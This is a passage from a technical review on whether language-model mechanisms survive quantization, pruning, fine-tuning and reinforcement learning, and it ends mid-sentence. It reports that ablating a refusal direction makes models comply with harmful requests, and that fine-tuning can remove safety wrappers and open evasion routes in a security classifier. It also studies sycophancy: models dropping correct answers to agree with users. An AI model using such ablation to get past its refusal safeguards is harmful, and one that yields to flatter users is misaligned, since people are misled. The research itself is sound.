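*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the mechanism for recalling facts survives quantization. Of 7,777 facts that Llama-3.1-8B completed correctly at full precision, the model got 2,116 wrong with GPTQ at 4 bits, though the correct answer usually stayed among its top few candidates. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got about 12% of their facts wrong.

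The researchers then patched activations from the full-precision model into the quantized one. At 4 bits, restoring an early-layer activation at the last word of the subject often brought back the right answer. The later layers could still use accurate activations, so the failures came from lost precision in the activations they received. Keeping the most sensitive weights at higher precision and amplifying the output of the most confident layer corrected 64% to 81% of the failures in the four models.

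At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero and patching the subject had almost no effect. Only about 10% of the neurons that responded most strongly were the same as at full precision. Even with just its first two layers quantized to 2 bits, Llama recalled only 42% of the facts it had recalled correctly at 4 bits. The researchers conclude that the components no longer work and need retraining. That may not hold for all 2-bit methods, since *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) nearly doubled scores on a mathematics test at 2 bits by keeping a small fraction of important weights at 16 bits.

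An investigator can use this patching test to distinguish a noisy mechanism from a broken one. They can also run the failing prompt through B at full precision and through its parent, A, at both precisions. If B fails even at full precision, quantization did not cause the failure. If B fails only when quantized and A fails even at full precision, quantization probably erased a repair. If A handles the prompt at full precision, numerical error is more likely, especially if A also fails when quantized. For unlearning, *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts better answers about the forgotten material as recovery only if answers to comparable other questions have changed less.

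### How precision affects internal features

Some coarse measures suggest that quantization changes little inside a model. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), Singh and Sajjad found that quantizing to 8 or 4 bits left the number of neurons that never activate about the same. Finer measures suggest larger changes.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as well as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. SAEs are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each ideally tracking one concept. The paper counts a feature as surviving if its activations before and after quantization have a correlation above 0.9 on the same text.

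| Bits per weight | Features surviving in Pythia-70M | Features surviving in Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

Quantized to 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the original even though nearly a fifth of its features had degraded. Features with weak activations degraded most. At 6 bits, 5% of features in the quarter with the lowest peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Features that rarely activate were no more fragile than others once Duan controlled for activation strength, which matters for failures that occur only on unusual inputs.

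These 4-bit results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, but Duan used simple rounding, with one scale per output channel, on smaller models. The autoencoder was also fitted to the full-precision model, so a feature that only changed direction would count as damaged. The effect of quantization also depends on architecture. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of image classifiers, maps of which parts of an image influenced the answer correlated with the originals at 0.98 in one 4-bit network and 0.28 in another.

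For a strong mechanism that both versions inherited, the presumption that they fail the same way is very safe at 8 bits and still reasonable at 4 bits with careful quantization, but it is weak at 2 bits under standard methods. Milder quantization is enough to weaken it for mechanisms that depend on faint features, and a mechanism introduced by a small late edit may already be gone at 4 bits. Even where the presumption holds, a probe or steering vector from the full-precision model needs to be checked again on the quantized model.

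### Pruning and refusal

Pruning can remove a part of the model entirely, whereas quantization introduces small errors in every part. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the two methods in chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In every compressed model it tested, a single direction, calculated in the same way as Tsatsos's safety direction, still controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

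The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was at least 0.99 after quantization but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning. Each method halved the model's size, which for quantization means going from 16 bits to 8, so the result is weak evidence about 4-bit models. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers selected directions. In most pruned models, the best direction came from a different word position or layer than in the original. In the one pruned model where neither changed, the similarity was 0.90.

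The similarity also did not predict how much refusal weakened. Two pruned versions of Llama-2 had similarities of 0.34 and 0.35, but plain harmful requests succeeded 60% of the time on one and 17% on the other, compared with 16% on the original. A pruned model can therefore keep the same kind of mechanism as its parent even though a detector or repair built for the parent no longer works on it.

### Damage that other components hide

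A compressed model that gives the right answer may reach it differently from the original. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Retrieval heads find the right name and raise its score. Copy-suppression heads then lower the score of a name the model is already likely to predict. When the retrieval heads weaken, the suppression heads lower the score less, and other components may contribute more.

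In Pythia-410M, a deliberately crude 4-bit quantization of ten retrieval heads cut their direct contribution to the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" by 1.70, but the gap shrank by only 0.54. Other components masked about two-thirds of the damage.

Larger models masked less of the lost contribution. With a better quantizer, 55% of it reached the output in the 410-million-parameter model and 91% in the 12-billion-parameter one, though the share rose unevenly with size. This is consistent with the finding that larger models flip fewer answers, because Gupta and colleagues compared models after roughly similar damage, and quantization may damage larger models less. They studied one simple task and left the suppression heads intact, whereas quantizing a whole model would alter those heads too. Still, a developer who finds that a small model tolerates compression cannot assume that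 its retrieval mechanism is undamaged, or that a larger model from the same family will tolerate compression equally well.

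## Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further, unlike quantization and pruning, so it can strengthen an inherited mechanism, weaken it, or add a new one. The earliest detailed studies found that fine-tuned models mostly kept their parents' mechanisms. Later work found larger changes, partly because researchers began studying tasks the parent could not do.

### One circuit in four models

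Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna was trained on user-shared conversations, Goat on arithmetic problems using LoRA, and FLoat on the same problems without LoRA. The researchers tested all four models on recalling which of seven boxes holds which object, a task that none of the fine-tuning targeted.

The researchers first located the circuit in the parent model. Working backward from the answer, they replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from a scrambled prompt, and kept the heads whose replacement most reduced the model's chance of giving the right answer. This gave 90 attention heads, and 72 remained after they dropped those that contributed less than 1%. They then neutralized every other attention head in each of the four models by fixing its output at its average value.

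| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the parent's 72 heads | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In Goat and FLoat, the parent's 72 heads alone did better than the entire parent model. When the researchers searched those two models for a circuit from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

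The same heads could still have had different roles in each model, so Prakash and colleagues tested their roles by patching activations between prompts. Some heads pass on the position of the right object in the list, and others fetch the object at that position. When they copied the position heads' activations from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first, the model tended to name the third object. The heads had the same roles in all four models, and the arithmetic training had mainly improved how well the model fetched the object.

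This is strong evidence of persistence for one task, which the parent already did far better than chance (14%). *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several newer studies in which fine-tuning also mostly reused what the starting model had.

### Old abilities under a thin layer

A fine-tuned model can retain an ability it no longer shows. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with small models whose original abilities they had chosen. They compiled programs directly into the weights of some models and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

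In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count how many times a given letter appeared in a string, and that letter was almost always "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b". They built the fine-tuning strings with exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

The fine-tuned model appears to have kept its old mechanism and learned a small addition, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. It lost its accuracy at counting "a", but when the researchers deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, it could count "a" again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of "a"s from its activations. This is a clear case of masking, since the old mechanism kept running while a few neurons changed the output.

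They also ran the experiment on models that write simple children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. With one fine-tuning method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never trained on twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists:

| Training steps | Model that had lost its twists | Control that never had them |
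|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The speed of relearning showed that one of the two models still had most of the ability, although counting twists before this retraining would have suggested that the models were alike.

These results hold best when fine-tuning uses a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues used a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and the higher rate changed the original computation more, especially when the model couldn't use the old ability as a shortcut on the fine-tuning data. They warn that fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose may accidentally remove a safety wrapper. If version B still has version A's fault under a wrapper, a version C fine-tuned from B could fail as A did.

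### Tasks the parent did badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies had mostly chosen tasks the parent model already did well. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematics problem that it did poorly. Its accuracy rose from 16% to 93% at continuing number sequences and from 19% to 93% at finding least common multiples.

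They found circuits with an automatic method. It estimates how much the model's output would change if one connection between components carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as one with a plus sign changed to a minus. They kept the top 5% of connections and compared the resulting circuits at successive points in training. Their measure of change was

Δ = (1/n) Σ (number of parts that changed from one checkpoint to the next) / (number of parts in the first circuit),

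where n is the number of steps between checkpoints and the parts are either components or connections.

Connections changed two to three times as much as components. The early layers stayed nearly the same, while fine-tuning added and removed connections mostly in the middle layers and added new components in the middle and later ones. Training all the weights gave similar results to LoRA, as did testing two larger models, and the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, changed most. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had formed new circuits, whereas Prakash and colleagues had found an old circuit with additions.

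A further experiment suggests that the layers whose connections had changed most were the right ones to target. Adding extra trainable weights to the top five of these layers gave 92.2% accuracy on number sequences, while adding the same extra weights to five random layers gave only 81.7%.

Part of the gap between connections and components may come from the measure. A component can remain in the circuit while most of its connections change, so components will tend to look more stable. The researchers also judged a circuit by how closely it reproduced the whole model's behavior, including its errors. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 16% of sequences right, so a faithful circuit mostly reproduced errors and contained little that the fine-tuned model could use.

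The two studies are compatible because Llama-7B already had a working method for tracking boxes, which training on a different task improved, while Pythia had no good method for these problems, so training on them had to create one.

### The same heads put to different uses

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned a single well-studied circuit in conflicting directions. This circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model does the same kind of name completion that Gupta and colleagues studied in Pythia, such as completing "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Its name-mover heads copy the right name to the output, and its S-inhibition heads keep the name-mover heads from attending to the repeated name. Its negative name-mover heads are a type of copy-suppression head.

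The researchers varied only the name at the end of the training sentences. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one. Before fine-tuning, this gap was 3.55.

| Last name in the training sentences | Effect on the output | Effect on the heads |
|---|---|---|
| The right one (Rebecca) | The gap grew to 11.56 after three passes through the data | The same heads did the same jobs more strongly |
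| A random one (Stephanie) | The right name stayed on top after three passes, but only just | S-inhibition heads suppressed both names, and name-movers stopped copying |
| The repeated one (Mark) | The gap fell to −11.06 after five passes | Name-movers copied the repeated name, and negative name-movers pushed it down |

Training on correct sentences amplified the inherited circuit. After 100 passes the gap reached 26.83, and the components that had joined the circuit contributed only 0.41 of it. Even the negative name-movers, which work against the right answer, became stronger.

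The random names damaged the model in a way that a test of only its top answer could miss. The model's name-movers no longer copied the name, but on a prompt about John and Mary, it still gave "Mary" the highest score, at 21.70. "Elizabeth", which was not in the sentence, scored 21.40.

With the repeated name, the important heads stayed in the same places but reversed what they did. An investigator who compared only the heads' locations would have wrongly concluded that the mechanism had persisted.

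Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences. The original circuit came back stronger than before, with the same heads in their old roles. They found the same pattern of amplification, corruption and recovery in a second GPT-2 circuit, which compares numbers. Because they retrained the models on the task itself, the results don't establish whether the old mechanism survived the corruption or the new training rebuilt it. Still, if nothing had survived, there would be no obvious reason for the same heads to return to the same roles.

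### Which mechanisms fine-tuning leaves alone

These experiments suggest that a mechanism formed in pretraining tends to persist through fine-tuning unless the developer's examples train the model to produce a different output. Shared lineage is therefore poor evidence that two versions share a mechanism that fine-tuning was meant to install or change.

The way training works gives a reason to expect this. Each step changes a weight w by

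−η ∂L/∂w,

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model does on the fine-tuning examples. If a mechanism has no effect on the model's answers to those examples, small changes to its weights do not change L, the derivative is zero, and the weights stay where they are. If it helps with the examples, training tends to strengthen it, as with GPT-2 and the correct names. If it produces the wrong answers, training works against it, either by altering the mechanism or by masking it.

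The argument is only approximate, because mechanisms share weights and training aimed at one can damage another. Researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does under comparable settings.

If the rule is right, the presumption of a shared mechanism is safest for failures that nobody has noticed. A developer who does not know about a fault is unlikely to include training examples that correct it, so the fault will probably pass to the next version.

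### Facts, truth and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B

A good test of the rule would compare, within one family of models, an ability that fine-tuning targeted with others that it did not. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. It covers the base model, Meta's Instruct version, and a version that another group made from the same base using only supervised fine-tuning on the Tulu 3 dataset. Meta trained Instruct separately from the Tulu version and also used preference training, so differences between the base and Instruct cannot be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone.

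To study factual knowledge, the researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then copied in a single activation from the same model's run on "The city of Paris is in France" and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and word position to map where the fact affects the answer.

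Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct versions had correlations of 0.98 or more. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero. Individual positions still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the seven sets, drawn from the Tulu data, the maps for the base and Tulu versions correlated at 0.997. This fits the rule, since training on facts that the base model already gets right should do little to change where it stores them.

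Activations patched from the base model into the fine-tuned models nearly always worked, but activations patched in the other direction often failed. The fine-tuned models could still use the base model's way of encoding facts, but fine-tuning had also added new ways that the base model could not use.

Du and colleagues computed a truth direction for each model from its average activations on true and false statements, and used it as a probe. The base model's probe worked about as well on the Instruct model as that model's own probe, ranging from 2.3 percentage points worse to 3.8 points better across six test sets. Steering with the base model's direction also changed the fine-tuned models' answers about as effectively as steering with their own.

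**Refusal.** Developers use post-training to make models refuse harmful requests, so the rule predicts this mechanism will change. The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They added each direction to Instruct's activations on harmless requests and removed it from them on harmful ones.

| Source of the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | Refusals of harmful requests after removing it |
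|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruct | 100% | 1% |
| Tulu version | 98% | 36% |
| Base | 8% | 95% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on Instruct in either test. The Tulu version's direction worked much better, even though a different developer made that model. Similar training seems to have moved both models away from their parent in a similar way. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that sibling models have more similar metadata than parent and child do. A shared refusal mechanism in these two models would therefore be poor evidence that the base has it too.

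In the same study, however, adding the base model's direction made the Tulu version refuse 85% of harmless requests, while removing it left that model refusing 99% of harmful ones. This suggests that the direction can still trigger refusal in the Tulu version, but that the model does not normally rely on it.

In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, while removing the chat model's own direction cut them to 4%. This looks like partial transfer, although Du and colleagues count it as a failure. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base model's direction reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%.

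The base Llama's direction may also have been a poor one, since removing it from the base model itself reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The researchers also had to use a different prompt format for the base model, and its best direction came from a different word position. The study therefore shows that a refusal direction found in a base model is unreliable in its descendants, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning always builds refusal from scratch.

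Du and colleagues also looked at "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident without changing which word it ranks first. The instruct and base models shared eight of their ten strongest candidates, with very similar properties. Post-training is known to change how confident models are, but these neurons stayed much the same, so the change must come from somewhere else.

### Detecting a topic and responding to it

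Refusal involves at least two steps, since a model must detect what a request is about before it can respond accordingly. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, argues that models share the ability to detect a sensitive topic, but that how detection leads to a response depends on each lab's training. Frank tests this on political censorship in nine open models from five labs, most of them Chinese.

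Frank trained probes to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects such as Tiananmen Square from 24 matched controls. Every probe was 100% accurate, which is little evidence of a political representation because probes for food against technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100%. With only 48 examples, each consisting of thousands of numbers, the two groups are easy to separate. A better test was to train a probe on five sensitive subjects and try it on a sixth. At their best layers, eight models averaged between 94% and 100% on this test, which is good evidence that they represent political sensitivity in general.

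The models' responses were much less uniform. Human reviewers read 32 answers that each of four models gave to sensitive prompts in Chinese. They judged 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to be propaganda and 88% of those from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B to be accurate. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the questions.

Models from different labs also differ in their pretraining, so comparisons within a lab are the most useful for studying lineage. GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 have the same architecture but different post-training, and GLM-Z1's included reinforcement learning for reasoning. An automated judge rated their Chinese answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (the full party line). GLM-4 averaged 1.08 and GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 prompts accurately in English but refused to discuss some of the same subjects in Chinese, so its weights still contained the facts and something language-dependent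 masked them.

Frank's evidence about the internal route is weaker. Removing the political direction from Qwen3-8B stopped its refusals, but the model then made things up, for example by replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. In that model, the direction apparently encoded facts as well as a policy. Frank reports that three other models answered accurately after the same operation. But in the 32 answers that people checked, accuracy rose only from 47% to 53%, a difference of two answers.

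Frank also moved Qwen3-8B's direction into GLM-4-9B, where it had no clear effect. This is little evidence about whether the two models share a route, because Frank did not fit a mapping between their activation spaces. Frank calls the division into detection, routing and output a descriptive framework, and other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

Even so, the distinction is useful for comparing related versions, because a model can inherit its parent's detector for a topic but respond to the topic differently. A probe may therefore give the same warning on two models when only one fails. The failure can also change form. Across three generations of Qwen models, refusals of sensitive questions in Chinese went from 6% to 25% and then to zero, while the answers moved closer to the party line. An investigator who counted only refusals would have thought the newest models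 were no longer censored.

### Failures that predate fine-tuning, and failures it creates

Most of this evidence concerns abilities or policies, but an investigator wants to know about faults. *H-Neurons* (2025) studies neurons whose activity predicts hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Detectors trained on these neurons in instruction-tuned models still worked on the corresponding base models, although activation strengths differed enough to make the original threshold unreliable. Instruction tuning also changed the neurons' weights very little. Hallucination of this kind seems to begin in pretraining and survive ordinary fine-tuning, as the rule predicts for a fault that the fine-tuning examples do not train against.

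Small changes in weights or activations do not prove that a mechanism is intact. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can have very high cosine similarity even when the features a sparse autoencoder extracts from them differ considerably. The detectors' success on base models is therefore better evidence that a mechanism is intact than the small weight changes are.

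Fine-tuning can also create a new fault within an inherited circuit. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec, a Llama-3.1 model fine-tuned for cybersecurity, decide whether to block commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language. Both models use broadly the same circuit, but in Foundation-Sec, fine-tuning concentrated the decision in fewer late attention heads and tied it to the full spellings of certain suspicious terms. The paper traces ways of evading the classifier to these changes. Because the weakness comes from what fine-tuning added, finding the shared circuit in both models would not show that they share the weakness.

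## Preference training and reinforcement learning

Preference training and reinforcement learning make a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were judged better. They need only those judgments, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs example answers for the model to imitate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common form of preference training. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt x: a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, give the loss for one pair as

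−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls by the same amount whether the preferred answer becomes twice as likely or the rejected answer becomes half as likely, so the data don't fully determine even the visible change in behavior.

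A common version of reinforcement learning, GRPO, samples a group of the model's own answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer gets a reward of 1, the correct answers each have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal.

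### What a reward leaves open

A reward of this kind depends only on the answer, not on how the model computed it. If a model can get a question right either by doing the arithmetic or by copying a hint, both methods earn the same reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model and four-option arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned that another person had suggested one of the options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect.

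All these runs started from the same model and used the same reward and the same underlying problems. Two versions can therefore share nearly all of their training setup and still differ in whether they have the fault, because of a detail of the data that is not part of the reward.

Soubki and colleagues describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

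ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait spreads if answers that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. For example, if half of a model's answers follow the hint, and a training step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and the probability of the other answers by 0.8, the share that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%. If the trait is measured in the model's activations, the equation needs a second term, because the same answer can get a different score after the step, for instance if the relevant direction has rotated. The equation is true by definition, so it can account for a change after it happens but cannot predict one.

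Which method a model ends up using also depends on how often it uses each one when reinforcement learning begins. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, the average change in an answer's score is proportional to its advantage times its current probability. The score of a method used 20% of the time therefore rises twenty times as fast as that of an equally successful method used 1% of the time. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. This effect gives some support to the presumption of shared mechanism, since two versions trained from the same checkpoint start with the same probabilities.

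### An inherited circuit with new triggers

Sycophancy, in which a model gives up a good answer to agree with the user, is a useful test case because developers often attribute it to preference training. Two models from one base might be sycophantic for different reasons if preference training creates the mechanism, but they probably inherited the same mechanism if pretraining creates it.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* traced the mechanism in multiple-choice tests. The prompts contained hints toward a wrong option, such as a user writing "I think the answer is B" or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. For questions that a model answered correctly without the hint and wrongly with it, the researchers reset eight attention heads to their outputs from the prompt without the hint. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to a wrong answer,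 pooled over four kinds of hint. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

They then tested whether post-training had built these heads. They took the weights that determine what a head attends to and what it outputs, and copied them from the base model into the post-trained one. The post-trained model still followed hints about as often as before. The copied heads still received inputs from post-trained layers, so the test shows only that the difference between the two models does not lie in those weights.

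Base models also follow hints, but testing them in chat format can hide this. Four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format, so there were few correct answers for hints to change, and the models looked resistant. In plain text, where they could answer correctly, they often followed the hints. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with hints, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

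Hints had more influence after the final reinforcement learning stage in 12 of 13 comparisons between DPO checkpoints and the models later trained from them. For Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the researchers ran the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Swapping random sets of six layers moved it less than 30% of the way when the sets excluded the layers containing the main heads. Some earlier random sets that included one of those layers moved it about as far as the middle layers did, so the change probably isn't confined to the middle layers.

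Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They followed 741 checkpoints of 30 open models from early pretraining to release. Each test began with a short moral story, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The researchers wrote a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it, then had the user disagree. To account for verdicts the model would have dropped anyway, they compared its response with its response to a neutral remark from the user.

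How much an opposing opinion raises a model's chance of dropping its verdict, averaged across stories, is distinct from which stories make it yield. This average effect was usually substantial before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, it was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and 59 points soon after instruction data was added to the training mix. Between the base and released models, the average changed by a median of 11 points in either direction.

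The pattern across stories was much less stable. Huang and Cai measured how well an earlier model's pattern predicts the released model's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predict:

I = 1 − (error using both) / (error using only the answers without pressure).

A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no added information. The scores below are for six released models that share a base with others.

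| Source of the prediction | User states an opposing opinion | User challenges the answer without naming another |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| The best sibling from the same base | up to 0.44 | up to 0.25 |
| The base model | up to 0.15 | up to 0.15 |

Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model both descend from Llama-3.1-8B, but in the peanut story they differed greatly in how much the user's disagreement affected them. The user's opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raised the Instruct model's only from 49% to 60%.

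The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. *Many Biases* located the parts that carry a hint to the answer, while Huang and Cai recorded which questions triggered the behavior. Post-training could leave the parts in place and change when they respond. The attention swaps fit this account. Swapping only the queries, the signals that specify which information a head attends to, transferred more of the difference between checkpoints than swapping only the keys or only the values.

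Neither study tested the combination directly. A direct test would reset the shared heads in Hermes-3 on stories where it yields and Meta's model does not. The closest evidence comes from *Many Biases*, which reset the heads in conversations where a user challenges the model's correct answer. This reversed 75% of the retractions in a Gemma model but only 44% in a Llama model. The inherited circuit therefore probably explains some of the yielding that Huang and Cai observed, and other parts of the model explain the rest.

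Huang and Cai found that the last stage, reinforcement learning after DPO, mostly left the pattern across stories unchanged. The one clear exception was OLMo-2 32B, which acquired most of its pattern during that stage. Their finding doesn't contradict the other results for this stage, because a stage can make a model yield more without changing which stories it yields on most.

An investigator who finds sycophancy in A can reasonably look for the same attention heads in a sibling B, but should not expect B to fail on the same prompts. Huang and Cai tested how well such prompt lists transfer by trying to predict the fifth of items on which the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3 model yields most. A list from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct and a list from a sibling was 50% correct, compared with 20% for guessing. Chang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement on jailbreaks between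 copies of one pretraining run, which does not contradict this result because those copies also had the same post-training.

### Similar models can respond differently to the same update

Lu and colleagues tested whether checkpoints that score alike on tests, which developers often treat as interchangeable, also respond alike to further training. They started with a partly trained OLMo-2-1B model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens and made six branches. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same DPO on helpfulness data.

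After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch and the safety branch were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then cut the web branch's refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0. A separate reinforcement learning run from each of the same two checkpoints rewarded only correct answers to greatest-common-divisor problems. Both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

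The order of the training data also affected how much refusal fell under DPO. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, refusal fell by about 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the branch trained on it first.

The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so it was not simply safer, and a harmful-content classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two branches. The safety branch's advantage under DPO shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training, from 9.1 points at a 1% share to 3.0 at 0.1%, where it varied widely between seeds, and to about 0.5 at 0.0125%. For a model trained on 4 trillion tokens, a 1% share would be 40 billion tokens, and Lu and colleagues did not test a window of that size.

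A short calculation explains why matching test scores are not enough. Let L be the loss that the next stage reduces and R the model's refusal rate, treated as a smooth function of the weights. As in supervised fine-tuning, one small step changes the weights by −η∇L, so refusal changes by about

ΔR ≈ −η ∇R · ∇L.

Tests before the update measure R, and perhaps L, but not their slopes. If refusal depends on the same weights that must change for the new task, the product of the slopes is large and refusal changes too, but if the two depend on separate weights, refusal stays the same. Two models with the same R and L before the update can therefore differ in whether it changes their refusal.

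In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) built a small example in which the internal difference is visible. They trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They trained some models on both tasks equally throughout, and others mostly on one task at first. They kept only the models with at least 90% accuracy on both tasks, which were all 100 of those that started mostly on one task and 22 of the 100 trained equally on both.

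Switching off attention in the second layer reduced accuracy on both tasks in the equally trained models. In the unevenly trained models, it cut accuracy on copying the first symbol to about 2% but left accuracy on copying the last symbol at 99%. When trained to refuse one of the two tasks, the models with a shared pathway also began refusing the other, at least early on, while the models with more separate pathways mostly did not.

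Lu and colleagues did not examine the internals of their branches, so a similar difference in circuits is only a possible explanation for their result. An investigator who compares two versions one training stage too early could be misled. The versions may behave alike after supervised fine-tuning, and the same repair may even work in both, yet the next round of preference training may undo the repair in only one.

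### How much reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning often changes a model's weights very little. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that it updates only a small subnetwork. *The Path Not Taken* gives three reasons: training keeps the model close to its starting behavior, the structure of the pretrained weights influences where changes occur, and limited numerical precision affects which changes register. As in quantization, rounding can erase small changes, so some of the apparent sparsity may reflect how computers store weights.

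The useful part of an update can also be simple. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, recovered more than 99% of the gain in reasoning by keeping only the largest rank-1 part of each weight matrix's update. That part grew almost linearly during training. By extrapolating it from early checkpoints, they sped up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

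It is tempting to conclude that the old mechanism must have survived such a small change. But consider what a rank-1 update does. It adds s·uvᵀ to a weight matrix W, where u and v are directions and s is a number, so an input x now produces

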